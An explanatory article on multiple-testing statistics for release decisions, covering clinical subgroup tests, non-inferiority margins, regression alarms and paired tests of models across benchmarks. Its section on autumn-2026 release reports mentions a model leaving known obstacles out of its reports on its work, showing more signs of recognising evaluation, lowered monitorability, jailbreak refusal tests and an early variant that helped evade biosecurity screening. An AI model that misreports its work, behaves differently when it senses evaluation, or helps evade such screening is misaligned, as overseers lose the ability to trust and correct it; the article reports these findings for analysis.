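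For comparison, raising the power of a stand-alone subgroup test from 42% to 52% would take 38% more patients at the 0.05 level, or 28% more at a third of that level. The 6% is small because the original trial used its subgroup data inefficiently, ruling out subgroup claims whenever the overall test failed. Once a procedure removes that restriction, further gains in subgroup power have to come mainly from more data.

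### Unequal subgroups

In the maraviroc trials, 63% of patients were in the subgroup whose other drugs were less effective. Rosenblum and colleagues use this split for a second set of calculations. They also give a weight of 35% to the scenario in which only the larger subgroup benefits and 10% to the one in which only the smaller subgroup does.

Giving up the same two percentage points of overall power now raises power by 12 points for the larger subgroup and only 5 for the smaller. A benefit confined to the smaller subgroup, which has 37% of patients, moves the overall average less, so the standard overall test would detect it only 29% of the time, compared with 58% for a benefit confined to the larger subgroup.

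Part of this gap depends on which optimality criterion is chosen. Rosenblum and colleagues also compute a minimax procedure, which minimises the largest expected loss across the scenarios in which at least one subgroup benefits. At 88% overall power, it raises power for the smaller subgroup from 30% to 42% but lowers it for the larger one. When the subgroups are equal in size, the minimax procedure and the original have almost the same worst-case loss. So when subgroups are unequal, a sponsor who says only that a procedure is "optimal" hasn't specified whose benefit it is optimal for detecting.

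### Rosenbaum's procedure and its proof

Paul Rosenbaum published a much simpler procedure in 2008. The sponsor tests the overall effect at 0.05 and, if that test rejects, tests both subgroups, each at the full 0.05. This procedure has strong control with two subgroups, although a similar uncorrected gate gave only weak control for 20 slices. It has strong control because, if the overall null hypothesis is true, the gate limits the chance of any Type I error to 5%. If the overall null hypothesis is false, the average effect is positive, so at most one subgroup null hypothesis is true, and the test of that hypothesis wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

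The proof requires exactly two subgroups, because with three, the average could be positive while two null hypotheses are true, leaving two chances of an error. The subgroups need not be equal, and the tests can have any correlation.

A sponsor who wants to keep 90% overall power can gain almost nothing over Rosenbaum's procedure. With equal subgroups, its expected loss is only 0.4 percentage points worse than the optimum. The elaborate optimisation becomes useful when the sponsor will accept lower overall power or can enrol more patients, because Rosenbaum's procedure cannot use either to make a subgroup claim unless the overall test also rejects.

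Rosenblum and colleagues also compare two procedures that do allow such claims. Bergmann and Hommel's 1988 improvement on Holm skips any combination of null hypotheses that can't be the complete set of true ones. For example, the overall null can't be the only true one, because a drug that helps both subgroups must help on average. The procedure's power to detect a benefit confined to either subgroup is still 5 points below the optimum. The Song–Chi method, which Rosenblum and colleagues extend to allow claims about a second subgroup, has close to optimal power for the first subgroup but is 9 points short for the second.

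### What happens without strong control

Controlling the familywise error rate (FWER) only when the drug has no effect anywhere simplifies the problem, but can leave the rate high when the drug helps one subgroup and does nothing for the other. Rosenblum and colleagues try this while still requiring 88% overall power. With equal subgroups, the resulting procedure has an FWER of 0.54 in that case.

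The optimised procedure rejects either none or all three of the hypotheses, because once the data make it unlikely that the drug is useless everywhere, extra rejections reduce the loss and break no constraint. If the drug helps only subgroup 1, rejecting all three includes a false claim about subgroup 2. Any increase in the procedure's power to detect the real benefit therefore also increases the FWER.

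In the unequal case, the FWER is 0.69 for a benefit in one subgroup and either 0.32 or 0.39 for a benefit in the other. The main text and the supplement give different values for the lower figure and assign the two figures to opposite subgroups. The supplement's version, with 0.69 for the larger subgroup, makes more sense because a benefit there is easier to detect.

These error rates are far higher than a careless choice of thresholds would normally produce. They come from optimising power under a constraint that covers only one scenario. This is a good reason to distrust a simulation that checks a testing plan only on two identical models.

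### Naming at least one subgroup

Rosenbaum's procedure can find an overall effect without finding one in either subgroup. In the equal-subgroup trial, this happens about 4% of the time when both subgroups benefit. The result is awkward because an average benefit implies a benefit in at least one subgroup, but the sponsor cannot say which.

Rosenblum (2013), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Simultaneously Detecting a Treatment Effect*, constructs procedures that sacrifice no overall power compared with the standard overall test. They are uniformly most powerful for rejecting the overall null hypothesis together with at least one subgroup null hypothesis: no procedure with the same error control does this more often, whatever the true effects. The proofs rely on intensive computation, but for equal subgroups a simple rule shows why no sacrifice is needed.

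Run the overall test at 0.05 and, if it rejects, also claim an effect in whichever subgroup has the larger z-statistic. If the overall null hypothesis is true, the chance of an error is at most 5%, as before. Otherwise, the rule can make an error only if one subgroup, say subgroup 1, has no benefit. The error is most likely when $\delta_1 = 0$, and it requires both $z_1 > z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2 > 1.645\sqrt{2}$. The sum and difference of two independent, equally variable normal statistics are themselves independent, so the probability of an error is

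$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\delta_2}{\sqrt{2}} - 1.645\right).$$

This probability is largest when $\delta_2/\sqrt{2}$ is 0.82, at $0.205^2$, or about 4.2%. The rule therefore has strong control of the familywise error rate, and it identifies a subgroup whenever the overall test rejects.

The rule can produce claims that look odd because the subgroup's own p-value is above 0.05. With subgroup z-statistics of 1.30 and 1.10, the overall p-value is 0.045, and the rule claims an effect in subgroup 1, where the p-value is 0.097. The claim is legitimate because the overall result has ruled out, at the 5% level, the possibility that neither subgroup benefits. But a sponsor would have trouble defending it to anyone who looked only at subgroup 1, and the claim doesn't establish whether the drug works in subgroup 2.

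The rule also cannot simply be added to Rosenbaum's. If the sponsor claimed an effect in the subgroup with the larger z-statistic and in any other subgroup that passed at 0.05, the FWER would reach about 5.6% for some true effects.

### The conditions behind the numbers

All of these power figures assume two disjoint subgroups that together make up the whole population, with known shares that the sample matches. They also assume normal z-statistics with known variances. Rosenblum and colleagues argue that yes-or-no outcomes and estimated variances should give similar results in large samples, which would cover test items scored right or wrong.

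The size of the trial matters at least as much. The 12-for-2 trade applies to a sample with 90% power for the overall effect and much less for either subgroup. If the sample were several times larger, both overall and subgroup power would be close to 100%, so there would be little to trade.

The optimum also depends on the scenarios and their weights. With equal subgroups, no procedure can beat the optimal one on all three measures: power when only subgroup 1 benefits, power when only subgroup 2 benefits, and average subgroup power when both benefit. Another procedure can do better on one or two of these by doing worse on the rest.

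The method is hard to extend to more subgroups because each one adds a dimension to the grid, though Rosenblum and colleagues thought that three or four might be feasible. *Optimal, two-stage, adaptive enrichment designs for randomized trials, using sparse linear programming* (Rosenblum, Fang and Liu, 2020) extends it to trials that can change which patients they enrol partway through, but still with only two subgroups.

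Optimal tests for separate hypotheses, with no overall test among them, face a similar limit. Karmakar, Heller and Rosset (2025), in *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control*, report that exact solutions are practical for at most three hypotheses. Dubey and Huo (2025), in *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control*, provide a fast algorithm for three hypotheses, but it treats them as interchangeable, which an overall effect and its subgroups are not. Karmakar and colleagues give up exact optimality to handle more hypotheses. In simulations with five and ten independent tests, their procedures have substantially more power than existing ones.

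### From rejections to recommendations

Even an optimal set of rejections may leave it unclear who should get the drug. Rosenblum and colleagues point out that rejecting the overall null hypothesis and the one for subgroup 1 does not establish whether doctors should give the drug to subgroup 2. They apply the same linear program to rules that recommend the drug to subgroup 1, subgroup 2, both or neither.

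One study compares two rules for recommending a drug to two equal subgroups. The cautious rule treats a mistaken recommendation as twice as bad as a missed one, and the other rule reverses the weights. When both subgroups benefit, the cautious rule recommends the drug to both 21 percentage points less often than the other rule. When only one benefits, the cautious rule recommends the drug to that subgroup alone 11 points more often.

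Both rules have at most a 5% chance of recommending the drug to a group that does not benefit on average. If a rule recommends the drug to everyone, this average covers the whole population, so the 5% limit does not protect a subgroup whose losses are smaller than the other subgroup's gains. Rosenblum and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative that limits the chance of including any subgroup that does not benefit, but they leave its trade-offs to future work.

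## What a release decision claims, and which error needs control

A developer usually releases a new model to everyone or holds it back, whereas a regulator can approve a drug for only some groups of patients. If the model is released, users therefore get any loss on one slice along with the gains on the others. Which statistical error matters most depends on what the developer claims in deciding whether to release.

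After testing all 20 slices, the developer could claim that the new model is better, either overall or on at least one slice. The developer could instead claim that it is no worse on any slice, or at least not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The developer could also look for regressions and report that the new model is worse in Spanish. Each claim requires rejecting a different null hypothesis, so a Type I error harms different people depending on the claim.

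| Claim | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall or on some slice | No improvement overall or on any slice | Announcing a gain that does not exist | Customers who pay or switch for the gain |
| No worse than the margin on every slice | At least one slice has fallen by the margin or more | Releasing a model with an unacceptable loss | People who use the model for that slice |
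| Worse on a particular slice | That slice has not got worse | Holding a harmless release | The developer, and users who wait for a better model |

### Better on at least one slice

A claim of this type requires only one of its tests to succeed, so every extra slice is another chance to make it falsely. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test. The null hypothesis is that all the separate null hypotheses are true (their intersection), and the alternative is that at least one is false.

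*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) works out the error rates for claims like these and describes the rule Spotify uses to decide whether to ship a product change. In an A/B test, a company gives the change to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with the rest. For an at-least-one claim with $M$ tests, the paper uses the Bonferroni level of $\alpha/M$ for each test, which is 0.0025 with 20 slices and $\alpha = 0.05$.

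Power needs no correction, because detecting a gain on one slice is enough. The chance that every test misses is never larger than the chance that a given test misses, and it is often much smaller. If the new model gains 2 points on every slice, each corrected test has only an 8% chance of detecting the gain, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 tests will.

The claim "better on at least one slice" is false only when no slice has improved, so weak control is enough for it. But developers usually name the slices that improved, and such a claim needs strong control because it can be false even when another slice did improve. For example, a developer might report an improvement in Spanish when only coding improved. Bonferroni provides both kinds of control, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

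### No worse on every slice

The FDA distinguishes trials that must succeed on several endpoints at once from trials in which an effect on any one of several endpoints could support approval. A claim that no slice has got meaningfully worse in a new release is like the first kind of trial, because it must hold for every slice.

"Meaningfully" requires a number, the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop that still counts as no worse. Write $\delta_j$ for the true difference on slice $j$, $d_j$ for the measured one and $\varepsilon_j$ for the margin. The null hypothesis is that the slice has fallen by at least the margin, $\delta_j \le -\varepsilon_j$, and the test rejects it when

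$$\frac{d_j + \varepsilon_j}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645.$$

With a 3-point margin and the 1.41-point standard error of a 500-item slice, the measured difference must be above −0.67 points for the slice to pass. The new model can therefore score slightly lower than its predecessor and still pass, but a measured drop of 1 point fails because a true drop of 3 points could too easily have produced it.

The developer can make the all-slices claim only if all 20 tests reject. The method is called an intersection-union test because its overall null hypothesis is a union (at least one slice has fallen by the margin or more). Each test can run at the full 0.05 level. Suppose the Spanish slice has fallen by 3 points. The developer would falsely claim that every slice is fine only if the Spanish test rejected, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 19 tests to reject as well can only make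 the false claim less likely, however strongly the slices are correlated.

The extra tests do reduce power, because each one is another chance for a good model to fail. In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, ten independent tests with 80% power each all succeed together less than 11% of the time. In the running example, a new model that is exactly as good as its predecessor on every slice has a 68% chance of passing each slice at a 3-point margin, and it passes all 20 about once in 2,000 releases. Even a model that gains a full point on every slice passes all 20 only 8% of the time.

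The all-slices claim needs a correction to the Type II error rate, $\beta$, instead of $\alpha$. The whole claim has power of at least $1-\beta$ if each of the $M$ tests has power of $1-\beta/M$. For 80% power across 20 slices, that is 99% per slice. The developer could reach this by widening the margin to 5.6 points or by collecting about three and a half times as many items per slice.

Testing at the full 0.05 supports only the all-or-nothing claim. If 19 slices pass and Spanish fails, the developer can't fall back on announcing that the model is no worse on the other 19. Each of those would be a separate claim with its own chance of error, and the correction for alpha returns. (In the worst case, where every slice has fallen by exactly the margin, at least one of 20 uncorrected tests will pass 64% of the time.)

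### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgment about how much loss the developer is willing to impose on the people who use a slice, so it can't be calculated. A loss of three points, or 15 items out of 500, might be acceptable for trivia but not for medication doses, and the method allows a different margin for each slice. A margin also permits small real losses, which can accumulate if each release is compared only with the one before.

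A wide margin can produce results that sound contradictory. With a margin of 5.6 points, a slice passes the non-inferiority test if its measured drop is smaller than about 3.3 points, while a test for a drop rejects the hypothesis of no drop at 2.33 points. A measured drop of 3 points would therefore show, at the 0.05 level, both that the new model is worse on the slice and that it is "non-inferior". Both are correct because the drop is real but probably smaller than the margin. A release report that gave only the second result would mislead almost all its readers.

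Schultzberg and colleagues show that the non-inferiority test and the test for a drop can both be significant only if the non-inferiority test's false-negative rate is below the other test's significance level. With both tests at 0.05, the margin has to exceed 3.29 standard errors, or about 4.7 points on a slice and 1.04 points for the whole suite. They recommend running both tests on the same outcome to guard against needlessly wide margins, because experimenters are free to choose the margin and often find the choice difficult.

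### The Spotify rule

The simpler form of the Spotify rule combines the two kinds of claim. A team ships a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. Success metrics are those the team hopes to improve, such as minutes of music played, and guardrail metrics are those it wants to protect, such as minutes of podcasts played.

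The whole rule is an intersection-union test with $G+1$ parts, one for each of the $G$ guardrails and one for the $S$ success metrics together. Only the success metrics offer several chances to succeed, so only they need a smaller alpha:

| | Significance level | Power each test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each success metric | $\alpha/S$ | $1 - \beta/(G+1)$ |
| Each guardrail metric | $\alpha$ | $1 - \beta/(G+1)$ |

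A release decision could use the overall difference as its only success metric and the 20 slices as guardrails. The overall test and every slice test would then run at 0.05, and each of the 21 tests would need 99% power for the whole rule to have 80%. That requirement raises the smallest true overall gain that the developer can plan to detect from 0.79 points to 1.26. Dividing alpha by 21 for every test is unnecessary for error control and would make the slice tests harder to pass.

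Some companies avoid multiple tests by combining all outcomes into one score. For a model, this would be the weighted average of the slice differences, with the weights stated. Schultzberg and colleagues object that such scores usually leave out the outcomes a company only wants to keep from getting worse. Including them may not help much, because a 3-point drop on one of 20 equal slices lowers the overall average by 0.15 points, less than half the average's standard error.

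The version that Spotify actually uses has two further conditions. No metric may be significantly worse, and no check on the quality of the experiment may fail. These tests can only block a change, so they never increase the chance of shipping a bad one. But a false alarm blocks a good change, and a Type I error in one of these tests is therefore a Type II error for the decision as a whole. Schultzberg and colleagues limit the total chance of a false alarm to $\alpha_-$, which they split equally among all the blocking tests. They then raise the power of the remaining tests to compensate. The chance that each success or guardrail test misses has to be at most

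$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta - \alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}.$$

(The paper's proposition has $\alpha$ where this formula has $\alpha_-$, but the proof gives $\alpha_-$, and the two are equal in the paper's simulations.) The formula comes from multiplying the chance of no false alarm by the chance of passing everything else. That step assumes passing the other tests doesn't make a false alarm more likely. Without this assumption, the permitted miss rate per test falls only from 0.75% to 0.71% with 20 guardrails, $\beta = 0.20$ and $\alpha_- = 0.05$.

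The simulations used five success metrics and five guardrails. When the metrics were independent and a change improved every success metric and harmed nothing, a design with no corrections shipped the change 26% of the time. Dividing alpha among all ten metrics, with no other correction, raised this to 32%. The full method shipped it 86% of the time, above the 80% target. When nothing had improved, the uncorrected design wrongly shipped up to 11% of changes, depending on how the metrics were correlated, and the full method wrongly shipped fewer than 5%.

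Schultzberg and colleagues also describe how experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when doing so would require too large a sample, but still look at it before deciding. Any developer with small slices will recognise the temptation. A metric left out of the formal rule in this way still influences the decision, and nobody then knows the error rate.

### Regression alarms

A regression alarm is a test for a drop on one slice. It needs no margin, and a developer can run it on every slice with the data already collected. In the running example, the threshold for a drop is 2.33 points at the 0.05 level and 4.0 points with a Bonferroni correction, the same as for a gain.

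If one slice has truly fallen by 3 points, or 2.12 standard errors, the chances of detecting it are

$$\Phi(2.12 - 1.645) = 68\% \text{ uncorrected}, \qquad \Phi(2.12 - 2.81) = 25\% \text{ corrected}.$$

With the correction, the chance of missing the drop rises from 32% to 75%. Correction makes a developer more cautious about releasing when the tests are meant to show improvement, but less cautious when they are meant to detect regressions, because the error it limits is then needless delay. A developer that advertises "strict multiple-testing correction" on its regression tests has therefore made it easier for a worse model to pass.

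There is still a serious case for correcting, because without it 64% of harmless releases raise at least one alarm. If every alarm blocked a release, the rule could approve an unchanged model at most 36% of the time. Adding items would not help, because the false alarm rate at a fixed alpha doesn't shrink as the sample grows. This is why Spotify's formula requires $\alpha_-$ to be smaller than $\beta$. A team that sees a false alarm on most releases may also start to ignore all alarms, including the real ones.

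All of this assumes that an alarm blocks the release. Suppose instead that an alarm leads to a second test of the same slice on 500 fresh items, and the developer holds the release only if that test also shows a significant drop. A harmless slice fails both tests with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, exactly the Bonferroni level, so the chance of wrongly holding a harmless release is again about 5%. But the chance of detecting a true 3-point drop rises from 25% to 47%, or to 62% with 1,000 fresh items.

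The procedure needs few fresh items because it uses them only on slices where there is reason to suspect a problem. A harmless release raises one alarm on average, so the second test needs about 500 items. Spreading the same 500 over all 20 slices would raise the power of the corrected alarm only from 25% to 26%.

Fresh items aren't always available, especially where experts have to write them or few people speak the language. The developer then has to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed drops. Leaving the alarms uncorrected produces about 0.95 more false alarms per release and catches an additional 44% of 3-point drops. If half of all releases contain one such drop, uncorrected alarms are the better choice when missing it does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one release in ten does, the threshold is about 22 times. Missing a drop in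 the quality of medical advice may easily exceed even the higher threshold.

The EMA's advice on consistency checks supports leaving alarms uncorrected for multiplicity. The FDA's guidance supports this less clearly, because it applies multiplicity control to safety outcomes that the sponsor assesses with prespecified hypothesis tests, a description that would fit 20 planned alarms quite well. However, the FDA's stated concern is false favourable conclusions, which do not include false alarms.

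### When no alarm goes off

A slice may have changed even if no alarm goes off. For example, if the new model scores 2 points lower than its predecessor in Spanish, no alarm goes off even without correction for multiple comparisons, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

Running the alarm and the non-inferiority test together makes this visible. With a 3-point margin, each slice has three possible results:

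| Measured change on the slice | Conclusion | Chance if nothing has changed | Chance if the true drop is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drop of more than 2.33 points | Worse | 5% | 68% |
| A drop of 0.67 to 2.33 points | Undecided | 27% | 27% |
| A drop of less than 0.67 points, or a gain | No worse than the margin | 68% | 5% |

If the new model is identical in quality to its predecessor, the developer should expect about 14 slices to pass, five to remain undecided and one to raise a false alarm. A rule that releases the model whenever there is no alarm counts the five undecided slices as passes. This rule would miss a 3-point drop on a given slice 32% of the time, or 75% with corrected alarms. A rule that requires non-inferiority would miss the same drop 5% of the time, but with slices this small, it would almost never allow a release.

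Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a deterioration is not evidence that there is none, and that requiring non-inferiority would be more rigorous. Spotify tests some metrics only for deterioration because asking every team to choose a non-inferiority margin would complicate the setup. They defend this as a reasonable compromise that still catches major regressions. It is reasonable for a company whose experiments are so large that a major regression would be many standard errors. But on a 500-item slice, even a deterioration test with no multiplicity correction has 80% power only if the drop is at least 3.5 points.

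### What recent release reports claim

Release reports from autumn 2026 contain all of these claims, usually without the details a reader would need to check them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. This is an all-slices claim, and "on par" needs a margin. OpenAI gives none with the statement, so the phrase could mean that the tests ruled out any drop larger than a point, or only that they found no significant drop.

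OpenAI's image tests show why the difference matters. They combine text and pictures in requests that the model should refuse. OpenAI reports a general improvement with one regression, on hate, which it describes as not statistically significant. On a slice like those in the running example, a measured drop of 2 points would also not be statistically significant, even if the true drop were 4 points.

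OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is stronger in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. This is good evidence of some general improvement, because if the categories were independent, two equally good models would produce that pattern in only 1 of 64 comparisons. It is much weaker evidence that every category improved. If five had clearly improved and the sixth had not changed, all six scores would still be higher about half the time. To show that every category improved, each of the six differences would have to be significant, but the 0.05 threshold would not need to be corrected for multiple comparisons.

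OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for each model's refusal rate on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick the model into giving harmful help. It gives no interval for the difference between the models. As OpenAI points out, the intervals also can't account for the choice of prompts, which attackers had designed to defeat earlier models.

The clearest regression OpenAI reports is a decrease in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the ability of overseers to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI released the model anyway and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses in which the model operates tools. An alarm therefore need not block a release, even when the developer accepts that the regression is real.

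GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's figure of a 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional workflows. Readers of a launch announcement usually can't tell whether the company chose the benchmark in advance or picked it from a long list because of its result.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI found the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Similarity on most evaluations is a weaker claim than similarity on every slice, because it allows losses on the rest, and it still needs a margin for how large a difference counts as similar. Mowshowitz does not find similar scores reassuring, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed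 more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated.

Whether a new model counts as an improvement can depend on which predecessor it is compared with. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model a "slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on its automated audit of misaligned behaviour, but an improvement over Claude Mythos 5. A developer who could choose the comparison after seeing the results would have two chances to report an improvement.

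| Statement | Type of claim | Slices named | Margin | Interval or correction given with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on par or better on all safety evaluations (OpenAI) | No worse on every slice | Yes | None given | Neither |
| GPT-6 Astra better in six under-18 categories (OpenAI) | Better on every slice | Yes | Not needed | Neither |
| GPT-6 Astra's regression on hate not significant (OpenAI) | Alarm that did not go off | Yes | None given | Neither |
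| GPT-6 Astra refuses more jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Better on particular slices | Yes | Not needed | 95% intervals, no correction |
| GPT-6.2 Astra gains 5.2 points (Rojas) | Better on one benchmark | Yes | Not needed | Neither |
| GPT-6.2 models similar on most alignment evaluations (Mowshowitz) | No worse on most slices | Not in the summary | None given | Neither |
| Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Worse overall on one audit | Yes | Not needed | Neither |

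One case from the same period followed the sequence of alarm and second test quite closely. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, partly on requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused these requests when the separate biological classifiers were off, unlike earlier models tested the same way. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every request on the task, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

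Investigating this alarm took about a week, a small delay compared with the harm of missing a real loss of safeguards. Users would have had some protection even if the loss had been real and missed, because every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout. The second test addressed a different question from the one in the running example, because OpenAI had changed the model between the two tests. It showed that the fix worked on this task, but only fresh requests could show whether it worked more widely.

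## Paired tests of two models across several benchmarks

Suppose the predecessor gets 445 of the 500 Spanish items right and the new model gets 429, a drop of 16 items, or 3.2 points. The strength of the evidence that the new model is worse depends on how many items the two models disagree on, which the scores don't show. The new model might have failed 16 items that its predecessor got right and matched it on all the others. If two equally good models disagreed on 16 items, all 16 would go against the new one only about once in 65,000 comparisons. Or the new model might have failed 71 items that its predecessor got right and gotten right all 55 that its predecessor failed. With that many disagreements, equally good models would produce a drop of 16 or more about 9% of the time.

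*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the uncertainty of the difference between two average scores cannot be calculated from the averages alone. A developer testing for regressions therefore has to keep both models' results on every item.

### Comparing flips with a fair coin

Kübler and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use an exact one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every item on which the two models agree, because those items don't favour either model. Among the flips, let $b$ be the number of items that only the predecessor gets right (losses) and $c$ the number that only the new model gets right (gains). If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The p-value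 is the chance of at least $b$ heads:

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}.$$

If the Spanish slice has 33 losses and 17 gains, $p$ is 0.016. The normal approximation behind the earlier calculations gives 0.012.

The two methods also have different thresholds. Fifty tosses of a fair coin produce at least 31 heads 5.9% of the time and at least 32 heads 3.2% of the time, so the exact test at the 0.05 level requires 32 losses against 18 gains, a drop of 2.8 points instead of 2.33. The higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate to 3.2% and the chance of detecting a true 3-point drop from 68% to about 62%.

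A developer who treated the two Spanish scores as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 1.41. The 3.2-point drop would then have a p-value of 0.063 and would not be flagged. The same mistake can hide losses on much larger suites. In one comparison by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B lost 485 items and gained 362 out of 20,282, a net drop of 0.61 points. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. Treating the scores as independent would raise the standard error from 0.14 to 0.49 points and the p-value to about 0.11.

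Many models answer with some randomness, so developers often run each item several times. Counting the repeats as extra items would be wrong, because repeating the same 50 flips a hundred times would make any imbalance look overwhelming. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs into one score per item. They then replace the coin tosses with a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen item differences and counts how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one. This test also works for graded scores.

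### Pooling, the largest drop and Fisher's method

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine several benchmarks into one test of whether the model has got worse on at least one of them.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains across all the benchmarks and applies the coin test once, to the totals. Every item has the same weight, so the result doesn't depend on how the developer divides the items into benchmarks. But gains on one benchmark can cancel losses on another.

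The largest-drop test measures each benchmark's imbalance in standard errors,

$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}},$$

and takes the largest value. To find out how large this maximum would be by chance, the developer replaces every flip with a toss of a fair coin, recalculates all the $z_i$ and records the largest, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated maxima that are at least as large as the observed one. (The paper's main text has this inequality the wrong way round, but its algorithm has it right.)

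Fisher's method starts from the separate p-values $p_1, \dots, p_T$ of the $T$ benchmarks and calculates

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i.$$

If the benchmarks are independent and nothing has changed, $X$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. Several moderately small p-values can make $X$ significant even if none is significant alone.

For the 20 slices of the running example, normal approximations give the following power at the 0.05 level.

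| True change | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice falls by 1 point | 94% | 31% | 90% |
| One slice falls by 5 points, the rest stay level | 20% | 78% | 48% |
| One slice falls by 5 points, the rest gain 2 | Almost 0% | 77% | Under 1% |
| Names the slice at fault | No | Yes | No |

In their own simulations, Kübler and colleagues find the same ordering for the first two kinds of change and describe Fisher's method as a good balance between the other two tests. *TFisher Tests* (2018) similarly reports that, among methods that combine p-values, Fisher's works best when every test carries some signal, and the smallest p-value works best when very few do.

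The third row is the most realistic for a new release, and there both the pooled test and Fisher's method fail. The pooled test fails because the new model is better on average. Fisher's method fails because improved slices have p-values close to 1 in a test for losses, so they add almost nothing to $X$, while the threshold still allows for chance variation in all 20 slices. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) reports the same weakness in more general simulations, where Fisher's method had almost no power when few null hypotheses were false and the p-values of the true ones were even slightly too high. The largest-drop test is therefore the better choice for a developer looking for one damaged slice in an improved model.

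### Naming every slice that got worse

Kübler and colleagues use the simulated maximum to reach a single verdict on the model. A developer could also use it to judge each slice. They would find the value $c^*$ that only 5% of the simulated maxima reach, then raise an alarm on every slice whose $z_i$ is at least $c^*$. If the slices are independent, this controls the familywise error rate (FWER) regardless of which slices have actually got worse.

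To see why, let $U$ be the set of slices that have not got worse. A false alarm occurs only if the largest $z_i$ within $U$ reaches $c^*$. The flips in $U$ are at worst fair coins, and independence means that real losses on other slices don't affect them. Adding the remaining slices, also with fair coins, can only raise the maximum. So

$$P\left(\max_{i \in U} z_i \ge c^*\right) \;\le\; P_{\text{fair}}\left(\max_{\text{all } i} z_i \ge c^*\right) \;\le\; 0.05,$$

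where $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the probability when every flip on every slice is a fair coin toss.

The requirement that the unharmed slices behave the same way whatever happens elsewhere is a case of subset pivotality, which *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) identifies as sufficient but not necessary for strong control. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) also gives a proof of this kind for brain imaging, where researchers test many brain regions at once.

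With 20 independent slices, the simulated threshold is about 2.80 standard errors and the Bonferroni threshold is 2.81, so the simulation adds almost no power. The simulation is still convenient when the number of flips differs greatly between slices, because it uses the actual counts instead of a normal approximation.

### What the tests found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues compared compressed models with their originals on six benchmarks totaling 25,282 items. The benchmarks ranged in size from 541 instruction-following tasks (IFEval) to 12,032 multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). The original models were Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. Most of the compressed versions stored numbers at lower precision, and one version of Llama-3.1 8B had some of its weights removed. For the 70B model, they left out the 5,000 mathematics items because a formatting mismatch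 gave even the original model a score near zero.

Even the unchanged Llama-3.1 8B had flips on 1.3% to 2.8% of items, depending on how it was run. Rerunning the same command produced 331 flips, with 328 on the mathematics benchmark, three on IFEval and none on the other four benchmarks. The model writes out its answers on both the mathematics benchmark and IFEval, so a tiny numerical difference early on can lead to different text.

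| Variant | Losses | Gains | Net drop | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, KV-FP8 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, w8a16 | 577 | 549 | 0.11 points | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 70B, KV-FP8 | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

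FP8 is an 8-bit number format. KV-FP8 compression uses it for the model's working memory and attention calculations, and w8a16 compression stores the weights in 8 bits but does the calculations in 16 bits.

All three tests flag KV-FP8 on the 8B model. The FP8 variant has almost as many flips but no net loss, so a rule that rejected any model with many flips would have treated the two alike. Comparing each benchmark's result with the simulated maximum would identify mathematics (448 losses, 347 gains) and MMLU-Pro (479 losses, 393 gains) as the benchmarks where KV-FP8 got worse.

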